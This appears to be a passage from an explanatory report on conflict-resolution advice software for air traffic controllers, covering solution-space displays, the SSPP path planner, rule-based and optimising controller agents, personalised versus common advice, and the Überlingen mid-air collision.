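A list makes it more likely that the controller's preferred solution is on the screen, but it takes time to read. Suppose that the software's first option suits the controller in 60% of conflicts, the second in another 20%, the third in another 10% and the fourth in another 5%. The controller needs 5 seconds to judge each option, and 30 seconds to solve the conflict alone if none of them suits. The average times are then:

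| Options shown | Controller takes the first that suits | Controller judges them all before choosing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 s | 17 s |
| 2 | 13 s | 16 s |
| 3 | 11 s | 18 s |
| 4 | 10 s | 21.5 s |

With these invented figures, listing four options saves seven seconds for a controller who stops at the first good one but adds more than four seconds for a controller who compares them all. Controllers who tried CORA, which typically listed about four options, spent a lot of time searching for one they preferred. Listing two options may be better if designers can't predict how controllers will read the list.

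The software still has to rank one solution first. A controller whose preferred solution always comes third still disagrees with the top recommendation, but can select their own choice more quickly.

### Showing every safe option

Designers can avoid ranking altogether by showing which actions are safe and leaving the choice to the controller. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026), in *Solution space path planning*, compare three displays of this kind:

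- The solution space diagram, which MUFASA and MAHALO used, marks blocked headings and speeds around the aircraft itself.
- The Highly Interactive Problem Solver (HIPS) draws zones on the map where the aircraft would lose separation if it flew straight there.
- The Travel Space Representation (TSR) marks the places where the aircraft could safely make a single turn before heading back to its route.

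In the symmetrical crossing described earlier, aircraft A and B are both flying at 450 knots and are 60 miles from the point where their tracks cross. The solution space diagram would block every heading within 6.8 degrees on either side of A's present one. A controller who wants to turn A by 7 degrees and one who wants 11 can use the same display, because it doesn't favour either turn.

Displays like this are already in service. In March 2024 Maastricht introduced LORD, the Lateral Obstacle and Resolution Display, which grew out of research on the solution space diagram. According to TU Delft (2024), it shows the full range of safe and unsafe actions, and controllers can customise it to their preferences. The trade outlet Airport Technology describes a German tool, CATO, that shows the conflict-free levels and headings for each aircraft, and reports that controllers handled up to 20% more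 traffic with it in simulations. SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Enhanced conflict detection and resolution support tools ease complex traffic management tasks* found that a "What-else" tool, which helps controllers look for alternatives, was especially important in dense traffic. These results concern capacity and traffic awareness, and don't measure how often controllers disagree with software.

A display that proposes no solution avoids disagreement over whose solution is better, but it leaves the controller with more of the work. Zou and colleagues note that such displays do not necessarily make traffic more efficient and often do not lead to optimal solutions. Controllers can still disagree with the display about what is safe for now. For example, a controller who plans to turn an aircraft twice may want to start with a heading that the display marks as blocked.

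### A path planner built from the display

Zou and colleagues tried to combine the two approaches in an algorithm called Solution Space Path Planning (SSPP). It recommends a complete route, which it finds by repeatedly calculating the same kind of safe area that a controller would see on a display.

The algorithm covers the sector with a grid of points 2.5 nautical miles apart and plans one aircraft at a time. It treats the aircraft it has already planned as moving obstacles with known paths. From the aircraft's current point, it looks for every grid point that the aircraft could fly to in a straight line. A point qualifies if it meets four conditions:

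1. The aircraft can go there and still reach its exit without exceeding the maximum delay, which was 300 seconds in the tests. These points fill an ellipse, because the distance to the point plus the distance from there to the exit must not exceed a fixed total.
2. It is at least 10 miles away, so that the aircraft doesn't have to turn again too soon.
3. It requires a turn of no more than 60 degrees.
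4. The straight line to it avoids closed airspace and keeps the aircraft at least 5 miles from all others.

The fourth condition takes the most computing, and the fastest version of the algorithm handles it by turning moving aircraft into fixed obstacles. For each possible heading, it solves

*|**p** + **v**t|² = 5²*

where **p** is the aircraft's position relative to another aircraft and **v** is the relative velocity it would have on that heading. The smaller solution for *t* is the moment when separation would first drop to 5 miles. Multiplying it by the aircraft's speed gives a point on the map, and the points for neighbouring headings join up into a wall. In the example, the wall stands 56.5 miles ahead of A on its present track and extends 6.8 degrees to each side.

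An algorithm called shadowcasting then scans the grid outwards from the aircraft and discards every point behind closed airspace or the walls. A single scan covers the whole area, so the algorithm doesn't have to check the line to each point separately.

The algorithm then has to choose among the remaining points. It uses A\*, a standard search method, which gives each point a score:

*f = flying time so far + direct flying time from there to the exit*

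SSPP moves to the point with the lowest score, works out the safe area from there, and repeats until it reaches the exit. Ordinary A\* checks only the eight neighbouring grid points at each step, which produces zigzag routes with turns of 45 degrees or more. SSPP can jump to any point in the safe area, so its routes are straighter and have fewer turns.

The search has two versions. The simpler one stores only the best route to each point. The other stores a separate route for each direction of arrival, because an aircraft's direction limits where it can turn next. Both versions can miss a safe route. For example, the next leg may be blocked for an aircraft that reaches a point at 13:00 but clear for one that arrives at 13:10, and the algorithm keeps only the earlier arrival.

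### What the tests showed

Zou and colleagues tested SSPP on a laptop with simulated traffic in the Delta sector, part of Maastricht's airspace over the Netherlands. Up to 20 aircraft entered at the same time and level, on random routes that crossed up to about 100 times. The researchers ran each of 50 sets of traffic with and without a closed area in the middle of the sector. The table shows the results with 20 aircraft and up to five turning points per route.

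| What the search remembers | How it checks for conflicts | Aircraft with a safe route | Average delay | Computing time per aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route to each point | Distance at CPA | 99.60% | 12.6 s | 7.3 ms |
| Best route to each point | Walls on the map | 98.95% | 15.2 s | 3.2 ms |
| One route per direction of arrival | Distance at CPA | 99.65% | 12.0 s | 216 ms |
| One route per direction of arrival | Walls on the map | 99.20% | 14.8 s | 91 ms |

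A third checking method, which compares the times when aircraft occupy each grid cell, was slower and found fewer routes. Zou and colleagues favour the version in the second row. It responds well within their target of 100 milliseconds, about the longest delay that still feels immediate, so a controller could try one change after another without waiting.

A success rate of 98.95% leaves one aircraft without a safe route in about every five sets of 20, and the average delays exclude those aircraft. The traffic was much harder than normal, but that is also when a controller would most want help. When limited to a single turning point, which is all that a TSR display offers, the same version found safe routes for only 91.25% of aircraft.

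The simulation left out several things that controllers argue about. All aircraft stayed at one level, kept a constant speed, turned instantly and followed their predicted paths exactly. Zou and colleagues suggest using a larger separation minimum to allow for the uncertainty, and changing levels when no heading resolves the conflict.

SSPP also plans aircraft in order, and the one planned second has to go around the one planned first. Zou and colleagues propose first come, first served, which is simple and fair. But a controller who would turn the slower aircraft, or apply the rule of giving way to the right, will disagree with the advice whenever the aircraft they would move was first in the queue. The algorithm could plan the pair in both orders and offer both results, but the controller would then get a list instead of a single solution.

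### Does a human-centred design make software easier to understand?

Zou and colleagues use "human-centred" and "interpretable" narrowly when they describe SSPP. It is human-centred in that they designed it to respond quickly and around constraints that matter to controllers. It is interpretable in that someone can inspect the search and trace how it reached a route. They distinguish this from whether people understand it, which only an experiment with operators could show, and they did not run one.

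Zou and Borst (2025), in *Algorithmic transparency in path planning*, showed 40 people without expertise in path planning how various algorithms searched for a route, at six levels of detail. With more detail, participants understood the algorithms more accurately and felt more confident in their understanding. But some levels confused them, especially when an algorithm behaved contrary to their expectations. A controller who disagrees with a suggested route also faces an algorithm that has done something unexpected, and has less time to study it. Zou, in *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management*, similarly concludes that time pressure and workload may make transparency less useful in operation.

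A controller may also fully understand the search and still dislike the result. A\* compares hundreds of points by flying time, while a controller applies a few familiar solutions, so SSPP's process conforms little to the controller's even when both choose the same turn.

### A common optimiser with a few settings

SSPP's basic version minimises delay, so its routes may pass other aircraft at barely more than 5 miles. Zou and colleagues therefore tested a second version with an adjustable objective:

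*cost = (1 − w) × delay / 300 s + w × 5 NM / separation*

Here *w* is the weight on separation, which is the smallest distance to any other aircraft along the route. A controller could adjust *w* directly, so the centre would not need recordings of that person's decisions. The controller could also set the limits on delay and the number of turning points.

In the symmetrical crossing, with A turning behind B eight minutes out, the formula gives a separation of 5 miles for a weight of 0.04, about 7 miles for 0.10 and about 8 miles for 0.14. Small changes at the bottom of the scale therefore have large effects, and a controller would have trouble guessing what 0.14 means. A setting in miles would be clearer, but the weight adapts to the situation. Four minutes out, when each extra mile of separation adds more to the detour, 0.14 gives between 6 and 7 miles instead of 8. The cautious controller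 in the earlier example also accepted less separation in the late conflict, where a fixed setting of 8 miles would have required a turn of nearly 22 degrees.

In the simulations with two aircraft, raising the weight from 0 to 0.8 increased the average separation from 36.3 to 43.1 miles and the average delay from 5 to 23 seconds. With 20 aircraft, the same change added only 1.9 miles of separation and a minute of delay, because the later aircraft had to fit around the earlier ones. These averages cover every pair of aircraft, including pairs that were never near each other, so they don't measure how much separation the weight adds in a conflict.

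A margin setting addresses the preference for which MAHALO found the best evidence, but it does not cover which aircraft to move, on which side or when. Designers could add a setting for sending aircraft behind or ahead. A setting for which aircraft to turn might not match what controllers do, because Westin's Swedish participants were poor at predicting which ones they would turn.

### Software that follows controllers' methods

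Designers can also try to copy what controllers have in common. A Delft group wrote three rules of good practice into a single cost function, as IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, describe. When one aircraft is overtaking another, the faster one should go around. When two cross, the slower one should pass behind. When they meet head-on, either can turn. For each pair, the software considers turning either aircraft left or right and gives each of the four options a cost:

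*cost = w₁ × time to CPA + w₂ × heading change + w₃ × distance at CPA + w₄ × airspeed + w₅ × new conflicts*

The score includes the time to the closest point of approach (CPA) because the controller has to keep watching until the aircraft start to move apart. The researchers tuned the weights separately for the three kinds of conflict until the option with the lowest score roughly followed the rules. The software can still break a rule, for example when passing ahead needs a much smaller turn.

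This partly answers Kent and colleagues' view that controllers' stylistic preferences are extremely hard to write into a cost function. A cost function with five terms was enough to choose among four turns, but planning a whole sector is much harder. Project Bluebird has tried to do that both with rules and with an optimiser.

Hawk, one of the two agents Carvell and colleagues describe, follows a decision tree that its developers built from expert interviews, training materials and discussions with instructors. The other, Falcon, represents each flight as a series of waypoints and levels, and adjusts them with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies its best plans and keeps the improvements.

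The researchers judged both agents by the standards of the five-month basic course for British trainees. Each agent controlled three simulated 30-minute exercises. Instructors wrote reports on each, and a certified assessor used the reports to grade four skills. A pass requires a satisfactory grade in all four.

| Agent and date of test | Skills graded satisfactory | Skills graded unsatisfactory |
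|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Hawk scored better than Falcon for controlling in the individual exercises, even in the first round, because instructors recognised Hawk's techniques. Falcon tended to seek highly optimised paths instead of orderly, repeatable ones. It did best at coordination, which here meant delivering aircraft at their agreed exit levels, because its developers had made that a fixed requirement.

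The written reports helped the developers improve Hawk. After the first round, an assessor commented that Hawk's plans seemed short-term. The developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and the second report praised its forward planning. Falcon has no second result, so the August grades can't show that rules are better than optimisation.

Neither agent passed. Hawk kept aircraft separated throughout its second assessment, but the assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to *ensure* separation in the fail-safe way the course teaches. A solution can therefore look familiar to controllers and still not be safe by their standards.

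Instructors don't fully agree about good controlling either. When at least seven of them independently scored the same 19 exercises, some performed by trainees and some by agents, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59. Their scores were as consistent for the agents as for the trainees.

A newer agent, Mallard, checks for the weakness that the assessors found in Hawk. It works in a future airspace where aircraft follow fixed satellite-guided routes with a parallel lane 3.5 miles to each side. For each conflict, it tries strategies from a ranked list based on controllers' reasoning, such as moving both aircraft to their left-hand lanes. It simulates each plan with different winds, slow pilot responses and 15 minutes without further instructions to the aircraft. If a strategy causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that too, and if it can't, it goes back and tries another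 strategy.

Kent and colleagues report that Mallard's behaviour matched expert reasoning in preliminary walkthroughs with British controllers and that it resolved conflicts in simplified scenarios. Carvell and colleagues plan to put it through the same assessment when it is ready. Mallard tends to instruct both aircraft, which may cause some disagreement, since IJtsma and colleagues say controllers prefer to turn only one.

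A shared professional style should reduce disagreement over manoeuvres that nearly all controllers find odd, but it can't satisfy two competent controllers who each want a different standard solution. The assessments also tested agents that controlled traffic alone, so they don't show how often a working controller would accept Hawk's advice.

### Explaining the advice

If software can't always suggest what the controller would have chosen, it can still explain its advice. In *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?*, Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked eight licensed controllers from four countries when they would want explanations. The interviews lasted two hours or more. Participants imagined a busy sector in which AI proposed turning one aircraft and changing the level of another, and considered 11 situations, such as doubting the advice or having to write a report about it.

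All eight would accept advice that matched their own assessment, and seven of them would not want an explanation. When they disagreed with the advice, half wanted an explanation, and the others did not or were undecided. One said they would mostly not need a reason for advice they had rejected. Another thought an explanation could completely change their decision. All eight wanted explanations to use in writing reports afterwards.

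These are opinions about an imaginary system from a very small group, only three of whom held a rating for area control, the category that includes en-route work. Still, they suggest that explanations should be optional, and one participant proposed a "Why?" button. An explanation is most useful when the controller has missed something, such as a third aircraft. If the controller understands the advice but wants more room, explaining the reason for a 6-mile margin won't resolve the disagreement. In MAHALO, fuller explanations sometimes lowered agreement.

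### Advising only when the controller seems to need it

Software could also cause fewer disagreements by rarely giving advice. IJtsma and colleagues tested a system that monitored the controller's decisions and offered advice only after poor ones. Before and after each instruction, the system counted the pairs of aircraft due to lose separation within five minutes. If the instruction increased that number by more than the best of the four standard turns would have, the system classed the decision as "self-complicating".

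The participants were 18 students and staff at Delft, none of them professional controllers, and the researchers analysed the results of 16. Each managed disguised versions of the same 15-minute traffic scenario, without advice and with advice that started after one, two or three self-complicating decisions. Once triggered, the software gave advice for 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before the software carried it out.

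The earliest intervention worked best for safety. Participants created about eight extra conflicts on average when advice came after a single poor decision, and significantly more when it came after three poor decisions or not at all. The software alone created three extra conflicts. Early intervention also reduced the number of short-term conflict alerts. The only loss of separation came after a participant had rejected an advisory.

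Participants still accepted about 85% of the advice, but they reported more frustration and gave the system lower acceptance ratings when it intervened sooner. IJtsma and colleagues present both as findings, although the drop in acceptance ratings was not statistically significant and they report no significant result for frustration.

The participants' comments give a more convincing reason to take the problem seriously. One wrote, "Sometimes I had another plan in my head". Participants often put an aircraft on a conflicting course deliberately to solve a nearer problem, intending to turn it again later. The software treated each instruction as final, so it recorded the first step of a sensible plan as a mistake and interrupted with a different solution.

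IJtsma and colleagues expect professionals to make more elaborate plans than students, which would make this kind of disagreement harder to avoid. Unless software gets better at inferring those plans, the researchers would rather give controllers clearer information and leave the decisions to them. SSPP can plan several turns in advance, but it has no access to the turns the controller has in mind. A controller could enter the rest of a plan before starting it, but this would add work when time is shortest.

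## When is personalisation worth its cost, and when is it not?

Group models, lists, displays and settings all cost less than a model for each controller, so individual models are worthwhile only when their added benefit justifies the extra cost. Westin and colleagues, in their account of MAHALO, and Westin, in the thesis that grew out of MUFASA, describe the situations in which they expect it to do so.

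### The published conditions

Westin and colleagues accept that it makes sense for every operator to conform to one system when following standard procedures or making decisions that software can easily optimise. They think this makes less sense when time is short, safety is at stake and the best solution depends partly on the person. Performance then depends more on whether the operator can cope with the work than on how close each solution is to optimal, so disagreeing with the software's advice may hurt performance more than a slightly longer route would.

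Personalisation is also worthwhile only if operators differ from one another and each is consistent. Westin and colleagues see little reason to personalise if operators already agree or the goal is unambiguous.

Time pressure strengthens the case for personalised advice, partly because it rules out the simpler alternative of displaying the safe options. Westin thinks such displays are particularly suitable when operators have ample time, since they can then solve the problem in their own way. He expects explicit personal advice to become more relevant as traffic grows and controllers become supervisors who only occasionally solve a conflict. But these controllers would also provide few recordings from which to personalise the advice, and their habits might become less consistent.

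Westin suspects that personalisation matters mainly for experts. Experienced operators trust their own ability, have managed without the tool and often like their own way of working, so they resist unfamiliar advice more. Novices have no settled style for software to match. The evidence is limited. Matching advice to a controller's own style raised acceptance more among the Shannon controllers than among the Swedish trainees, but these were separate experiments and only nine trainees took part.

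Westin suggests that personalised advice helps most while a tool is new. Later, controllers can judge the tool by its record, and Westin expects trust and perceived reliability to matter more. If so, a centre could keep paying for personalisation every year as its benefit shrinks.

Personalised advice would also need recordings made before anyone had used the tool. In the trainee experiment, a more detailed display led trainees to make more speed changes, so advice based on recordings from the simpler display may no longer have matched what they wanted. Westin concludes that a solution that suits a controller on one display may not suit them on another.

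### A rough break-even calculation

These conditions don't show how large the benefit might be. The following estimate is not from a published study, but it uses the MUFASA result that controllers accepted 75.0% of advisories that repeated their own solution and 56.6% of those that repeated a colleague's.

Suppose that personal advice matches the controller's choice in a share *p* of conflicts, and that a single policy for everyone matches it in a share *s*. If controllers accept matching and non-matching advice at the MUFASA rates, they accept this percentage of personal advice:

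*75.0p + 56.6(1 − p) = 56.6 + 18.4p*

The formula for the single policy is the same with *s* in place of *p*. Personalising therefore raises acceptance by

*(p − s) × 18.4 percentage points*

The last column of the table applies the same method to the controller's time. Assuming that a controller needs 30 seconds to solve a conflict without help, a match saves about 6.5 seconds on average.

| Personal advice matches (p) | Single policy matches (s) | Change in acceptance | Controller time saved per advisory |
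|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50% | +5.5 points, or one advisory in 18 | 2.0 s |
| 70% | 50% | +3.7 points, or one in 27 | 1.3 s |
| 80% | 75% | +0.9 points, or one in 109 | 0.3 s |
| 80% | 95% | −2.8 points, or one in 36 | −1.0 s |

Personalised advice does worse in the last row because nearly all controllers want the same thing, and a model trained on one controller's recordings predicts it wrongly more often than a common rule would. This could easily happen in conflicts like those at Shannon in which nearly every controller kept the aircraft in their existing order.

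Nobody has measured *p* or *s* for working controllers who use such a tool every day. The closest figure comes from van Rooijen and colleagues, whose personal networks outperformed general ones by about four percentage points. With that advantage, personalising would raise acceptance by 0.7 percentage points, or about one more accepted advisory in every 140.

The figure of 18.4 may itself be too low, because controllers don't always want to repeat their old solutions. If a replay matched what the controller wanted that day in 70% of cases, and a colleague's solution did so in 20%, the MUFASA results would imply that controllers accepted 86% of the advice they wanted and 49% of the rest. This gap is twice as large, so the gain in the first row would be 11 points. But the non-matching advice in MUFASA was deliberately different, and controllers would probably accept more of the advice that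 was only a few degrees off.

A higher acceptance rate has no value in itself. It matters if controllers save time, keep using a helpful tool or make better decisions. A centre could compare the benefits and costs like this:

*net value per advisory = (p − s) × value of a match − value of extra distance flown − yearly running cost / advisories per year*

In the first row, personal advice saves two seconds per advisory. If 300 controllers each receive ten advisories a shift and work 200 shifts a year, they save about 330 hours a year in total. Under the assumptions in the earlier section on costs, new recordings for newcomers and sector changes take about 625 controller hours a year. The saving outweighs this only if a second at the radar is worth about twice as much as a second in the simulator. That is plausible, because controllers' capacity at busy times limits how much traffic a sector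 can take. But this comparison excludes the first 7,500 hours of recordings and all the work of engineers and regulators.

Personal advice can also make flights longer. Suppose that it aims for 8 miles of separation where the common policy would aim for 5. In the symmetrical crossing, this adds 1.2 miles to an early turn. The extra distance counts as a loss only if the controller would have accepted the shorter solution, since a controller who rejects it will probably choose the longer one anyway. With 57% acceptance and a 30-point difference between *p* and *s*, the average loss is

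*0.3 × 0.57 × 1.2 = 0.2 miles per advisory*

This is 1.6 seconds of flying at 450 knots, while the controller saves two seconds. A real policy would leave more than 5 miles, which would reduce the loss.

Nobody has measured how long the gain in acceptance lasts, how much time controllers in a real control room lose after rejecting advice, or whether personalised advice keeps them using a tool they would otherwise ignore. The harm from copied errors is also unknown, and it could outweigh everything else in the formula.

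### Consistency and consensus

A centre can rule out many personal models before it builds any, by comparing how often controllers agree with themselves and with each other. Suppose that one controller sends an aircraft behind the other with probability *a*, and a second controller does so with probability *b*. The first makes the same choice twice in a row with probability *a² + (1 − a)²*. The two controllers make the same choice as each other with probability *ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)*. If consistency is the average of their two self-agreement figures, the algebra gives

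*consistency − consensus = (a − b)²*

If one controller passes behind 90% of the time and the other 10%, each agrees with themselves in 82% of cases but with the other in only 18%. If both pass behind 60% of the time, all these figures are 52% and a personal model adds nothing. For a personal model to help, controllers must agree with themselves more often than with each other, and their most common choices must also differ.

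The formula also means that two controllers can't agree with each other more than they agree, on average, with themselves. Low consistency therefore rules out high consensus on a single decision in a single situation. The two can occur together only when controllers share an aim but vary how they achieve it. At Shannon, for example, controllers often agreed on which aircraft should pass ahead but achieved this in many different ways.

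| | Controllers mostly agree | Controllers differ |
|---|---|---|
| Each controller is consistent | Use one shared rule or model, for example to leave the leading aircraft in the lead. | Use a setting or a group model, for example for passing ahead or behind in a symmetrical conflict. Build personal models only if the further gain covers their cost. |
| Each controller is inconsistent | Fix the shared aim and leave the means open, for example by keeping the order but letting the controller choose which aircraft to turn. | Show the safe options or offer an efficient default that is easy to change, for example for the exact turn and its timing. |

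It is more useful to sort decisions into these cells than to sort controllers, because the right cell can change from one conflict to the next. In one of Westin's Shannon conflicts, 12 of the 16 controllers consistently instructed only one aircraft. In another, eight of the same 16 consistently instructed both, and two consistently instructed one. A profile that recorded "prefers to move one aircraft" would have failed for many of them when the geometry changed.

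### Separation margin

The separation margin is a good setting to let controllers adjust, because they differ in how much room they leave between aircraft and no single distance above the legal minimum is right. Westin and colleagues suggest an optimising system with a few settings that controllers can tune, and they name the margin as the most promising one.

The break-even calculation also looks better for a setting than for a model. A controller can choose a margin in a moment, without 25 hours of recordings, so the running cost is close to zero and even a small improvement in *s* is worthwhile. The main remaining drawback is extra distance, which a centre can limit by imposing a maximum.

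One fixed separation distance per controller may not be enough. Westin cites research showing that controllers aim for different distances depending on their workload. He suggests that software could wait longer before resolving a conflict when the controller has time, to keep detours short, and act earlier with a larger margin when traffic is heavy. Controllers might therefore want separate settings for quiet and busy periods.

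The lowest value the setting allows must also be above the legal minimum. Westin noticed that controllers sometimes made very tight turns, perhaps because the solution space diagram showed them exactly where the limit was.

### Cockpit collision avoidance

Personalised advice seems hard to justify for collision avoidance in the cockpit, because two crews have to act at the same moment and each solution works only if the other crew does its part. Collision avoidance does seem to meet several of the conditions for personalising, since crews have only seconds, there may be two equally good solutions, and pilots could have their own habits.

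Large aircraft carry an Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), most commonly TCAS II, which detects nearby aircraft and instructs the crew to climb or descend if a collision threatens. If both aircraft have it, the two units coordinate by data link so that one crew climbs while the other descends. According to *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, the aim is for the aircraft to pass 300 to 700 feet apart vertically, which is well below the separation that controllers maintain.

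On the night of 1 July 2002, this arrangement failed near Überlingen in southern Germany. A Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying north and a Tupolev 154 flying west with 60 passengers were on crossing paths at right angles, both at 36,000 feet and under the control of the Zurich centre. The German accident investigation bureau, BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

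| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert |
| 21:34:49 | Still level | The controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | Cockpit advisory to descend, which the pilot follows | Cockpit advisory to climb, as the crew begins to descend |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | The controller repeats the instruction and the crew acknowledges it |
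| 21:35:10 | Cockpit advisory to descend faster | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | The crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in | Descending |
| 21:35:24 | Descending | Cockpit advisory to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died. In the Tupolev, a copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that the cockpit advisory was to climb. The pilot in command answered, "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. The copilot questioned the descent again, but nobody in the cockpit said that the advisory had priority.

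The controller had noticed the conflict too late. He was alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, a practice that management had tolerated for years. His visual conflict alert and the direct telephone lines were off because of technical work. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger more than two minutes before the collision but could not get through to him.

Either the controller's instruction or the cockpit advisories could have prevented the collision. The Tupolev had descended 1,110 feet by the crossing, so it would have passed well below the Boeing if the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet. If both crews had followed their advisories, the Tupolev would have climbed while the Boeing descended. They collided because the Tupolev's crew descended as the controller instructed, while the Boeing's crew descended as their cockpit advisory instructed.

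BFU found that the rules did not clearly rule this out, because international regulations, national procedures, and the operators' and manufacturer's instructions were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev operator's manual described air traffic control as having the highest priority in collision avoidance.

Individual preferences would make such failures more likely. If each crew independently chooses to climb with probability *c*, both move in the same direction with probability

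*c² + (1 − c)²*

If two pilots independently choose whether to climb or descend, and each is equally likely to climb, the chance that they choose the same manoeuvre is never less than one half. If all pilots chose to climb 90% of the time, it would be 82%, so even perfect agreement about the best manoeuvre wouldn't help. The common policy has to be that each crew follows the manoeuvre its equipment assigns.

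Three months after the accident, BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow cockpit advisories whatever the controller says. The procedures of ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, now require this and forbid pilots to manoeuvre against the advisory. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* sets the same order of priority. Pilots may depart from the advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and ICAO gives stall, windshear and ground-proximity warnings precedence over it.

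A common policy still depends on people following it. EASA calls a timely response by the crew the single most important factor in the system's performance, and warns that some manuals could lead pilots to disregard an advisory because of what they see outside. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) found in radar recordings from the busiest part of European airspace that crews often did not fly the advisories correctly. If each crew complies 90% of the time, independently of the other, both comply in only 81% of encounters.

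The policy allows aircraft to carry different equipment. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) covers both TCAS II version 7.1 and a newer design, ACAS X. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* requires the two to remain fully interoperable. Designers can therefore improve each unit's calculations as long as the two units still coordinate which aircraft climbs.

Software that advises controllers also has to follow this order of priority. The Zurich controller repeated his instruction without knowing that the equipment had issued a climb advisory to the Tupolev's crew, and BFU later recommended sending cockpit advisories to control centres automatically. A resolution tool without that information could make the same mistake, however well it matched the controller's style.

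### Standard procedures and the flight deck

Two pilots in one cockpit also need to coordinate, though usually with more time. Standard procedures let each pilot anticipate what the other will do and notice when something is missing. BFU found that neither operator's manual described in detail each crew member's tasks during a cockpit advisory. In the Boeing, the copilot had left his seat just before the alert, so the captain had to fly the manoeuvre and handle the radio alone until the copilot returned. A model of the captain's personal habits would not have replaced agreed roles.

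Westin considers the flight deck a good example of a workplace where common procedures have served well, even though pilots differ. He notes that they develop their own routines and standards despite tight regulation, and that experienced pilots may resist new automation that works differently. Personal models might therefore seem suitable based on the consistency and consensus table alone, but the need to coordinate is a reason against them.

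Westin also cites accidents that investigators have linked to pilots not understanding the automation, including Air France flight 447 and Asiana flight 214. He calls for automation that shows more clearly what it is doing, and suggests that personalised interaction could help. A cockpit could adapt how much it explains to each pilot without changing what the aircraft does, so the other pilot could still predict the next step. That would be harder if the procedure itself varied.

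Common working methods also help managers estimate how much traffic a controller can handle, which they use to divide the airspace into sectors and decide how many people to put on duty. Westin warns that these estimates become less reliable if the system encourages individual differences. This would affect the whole centre, so a trial that measured each controller separately would miss it.

### Adaptive cruise control

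Westin thinks personalisation may be most useful in everyday systems such as adaptive cruise control, where optimal performance matters less. Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a set distance from the one in front, but drivers differ in how close they like to follow and how sharply they like to brake. Designers can let them choose among styles such as economical and sporting, within safe limits. Westin expects drivers whose own style falls outside those limits to complain.

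Personal settings for following distance can work even though many drivers share the road, because the driver ahead, unlike the two crews at Überlingen, doesn't have to make a matching choice at the same moment. A gap of 2 seconds is as compatible with the car in front as a gap of 1.5 seconds.

Personalised driving settings also affect other road users. Westin points out that traffic would be easier to predict if all cars behaved alike. Longer gaps also reduce how many cars a road can carry. If 5-metre cars travel at 108 km/h, a lane carries about 2,160 an hour with 1.5-second gaps and about 1,660 with 2-second gaps. One cautious driver makes little difference, but if most drivers choose the longer gap, the road loses almost a quarter of its capacity. Similarly, in a busy sector, the extra separation one controller prefers may leave less room for the next aircraft.
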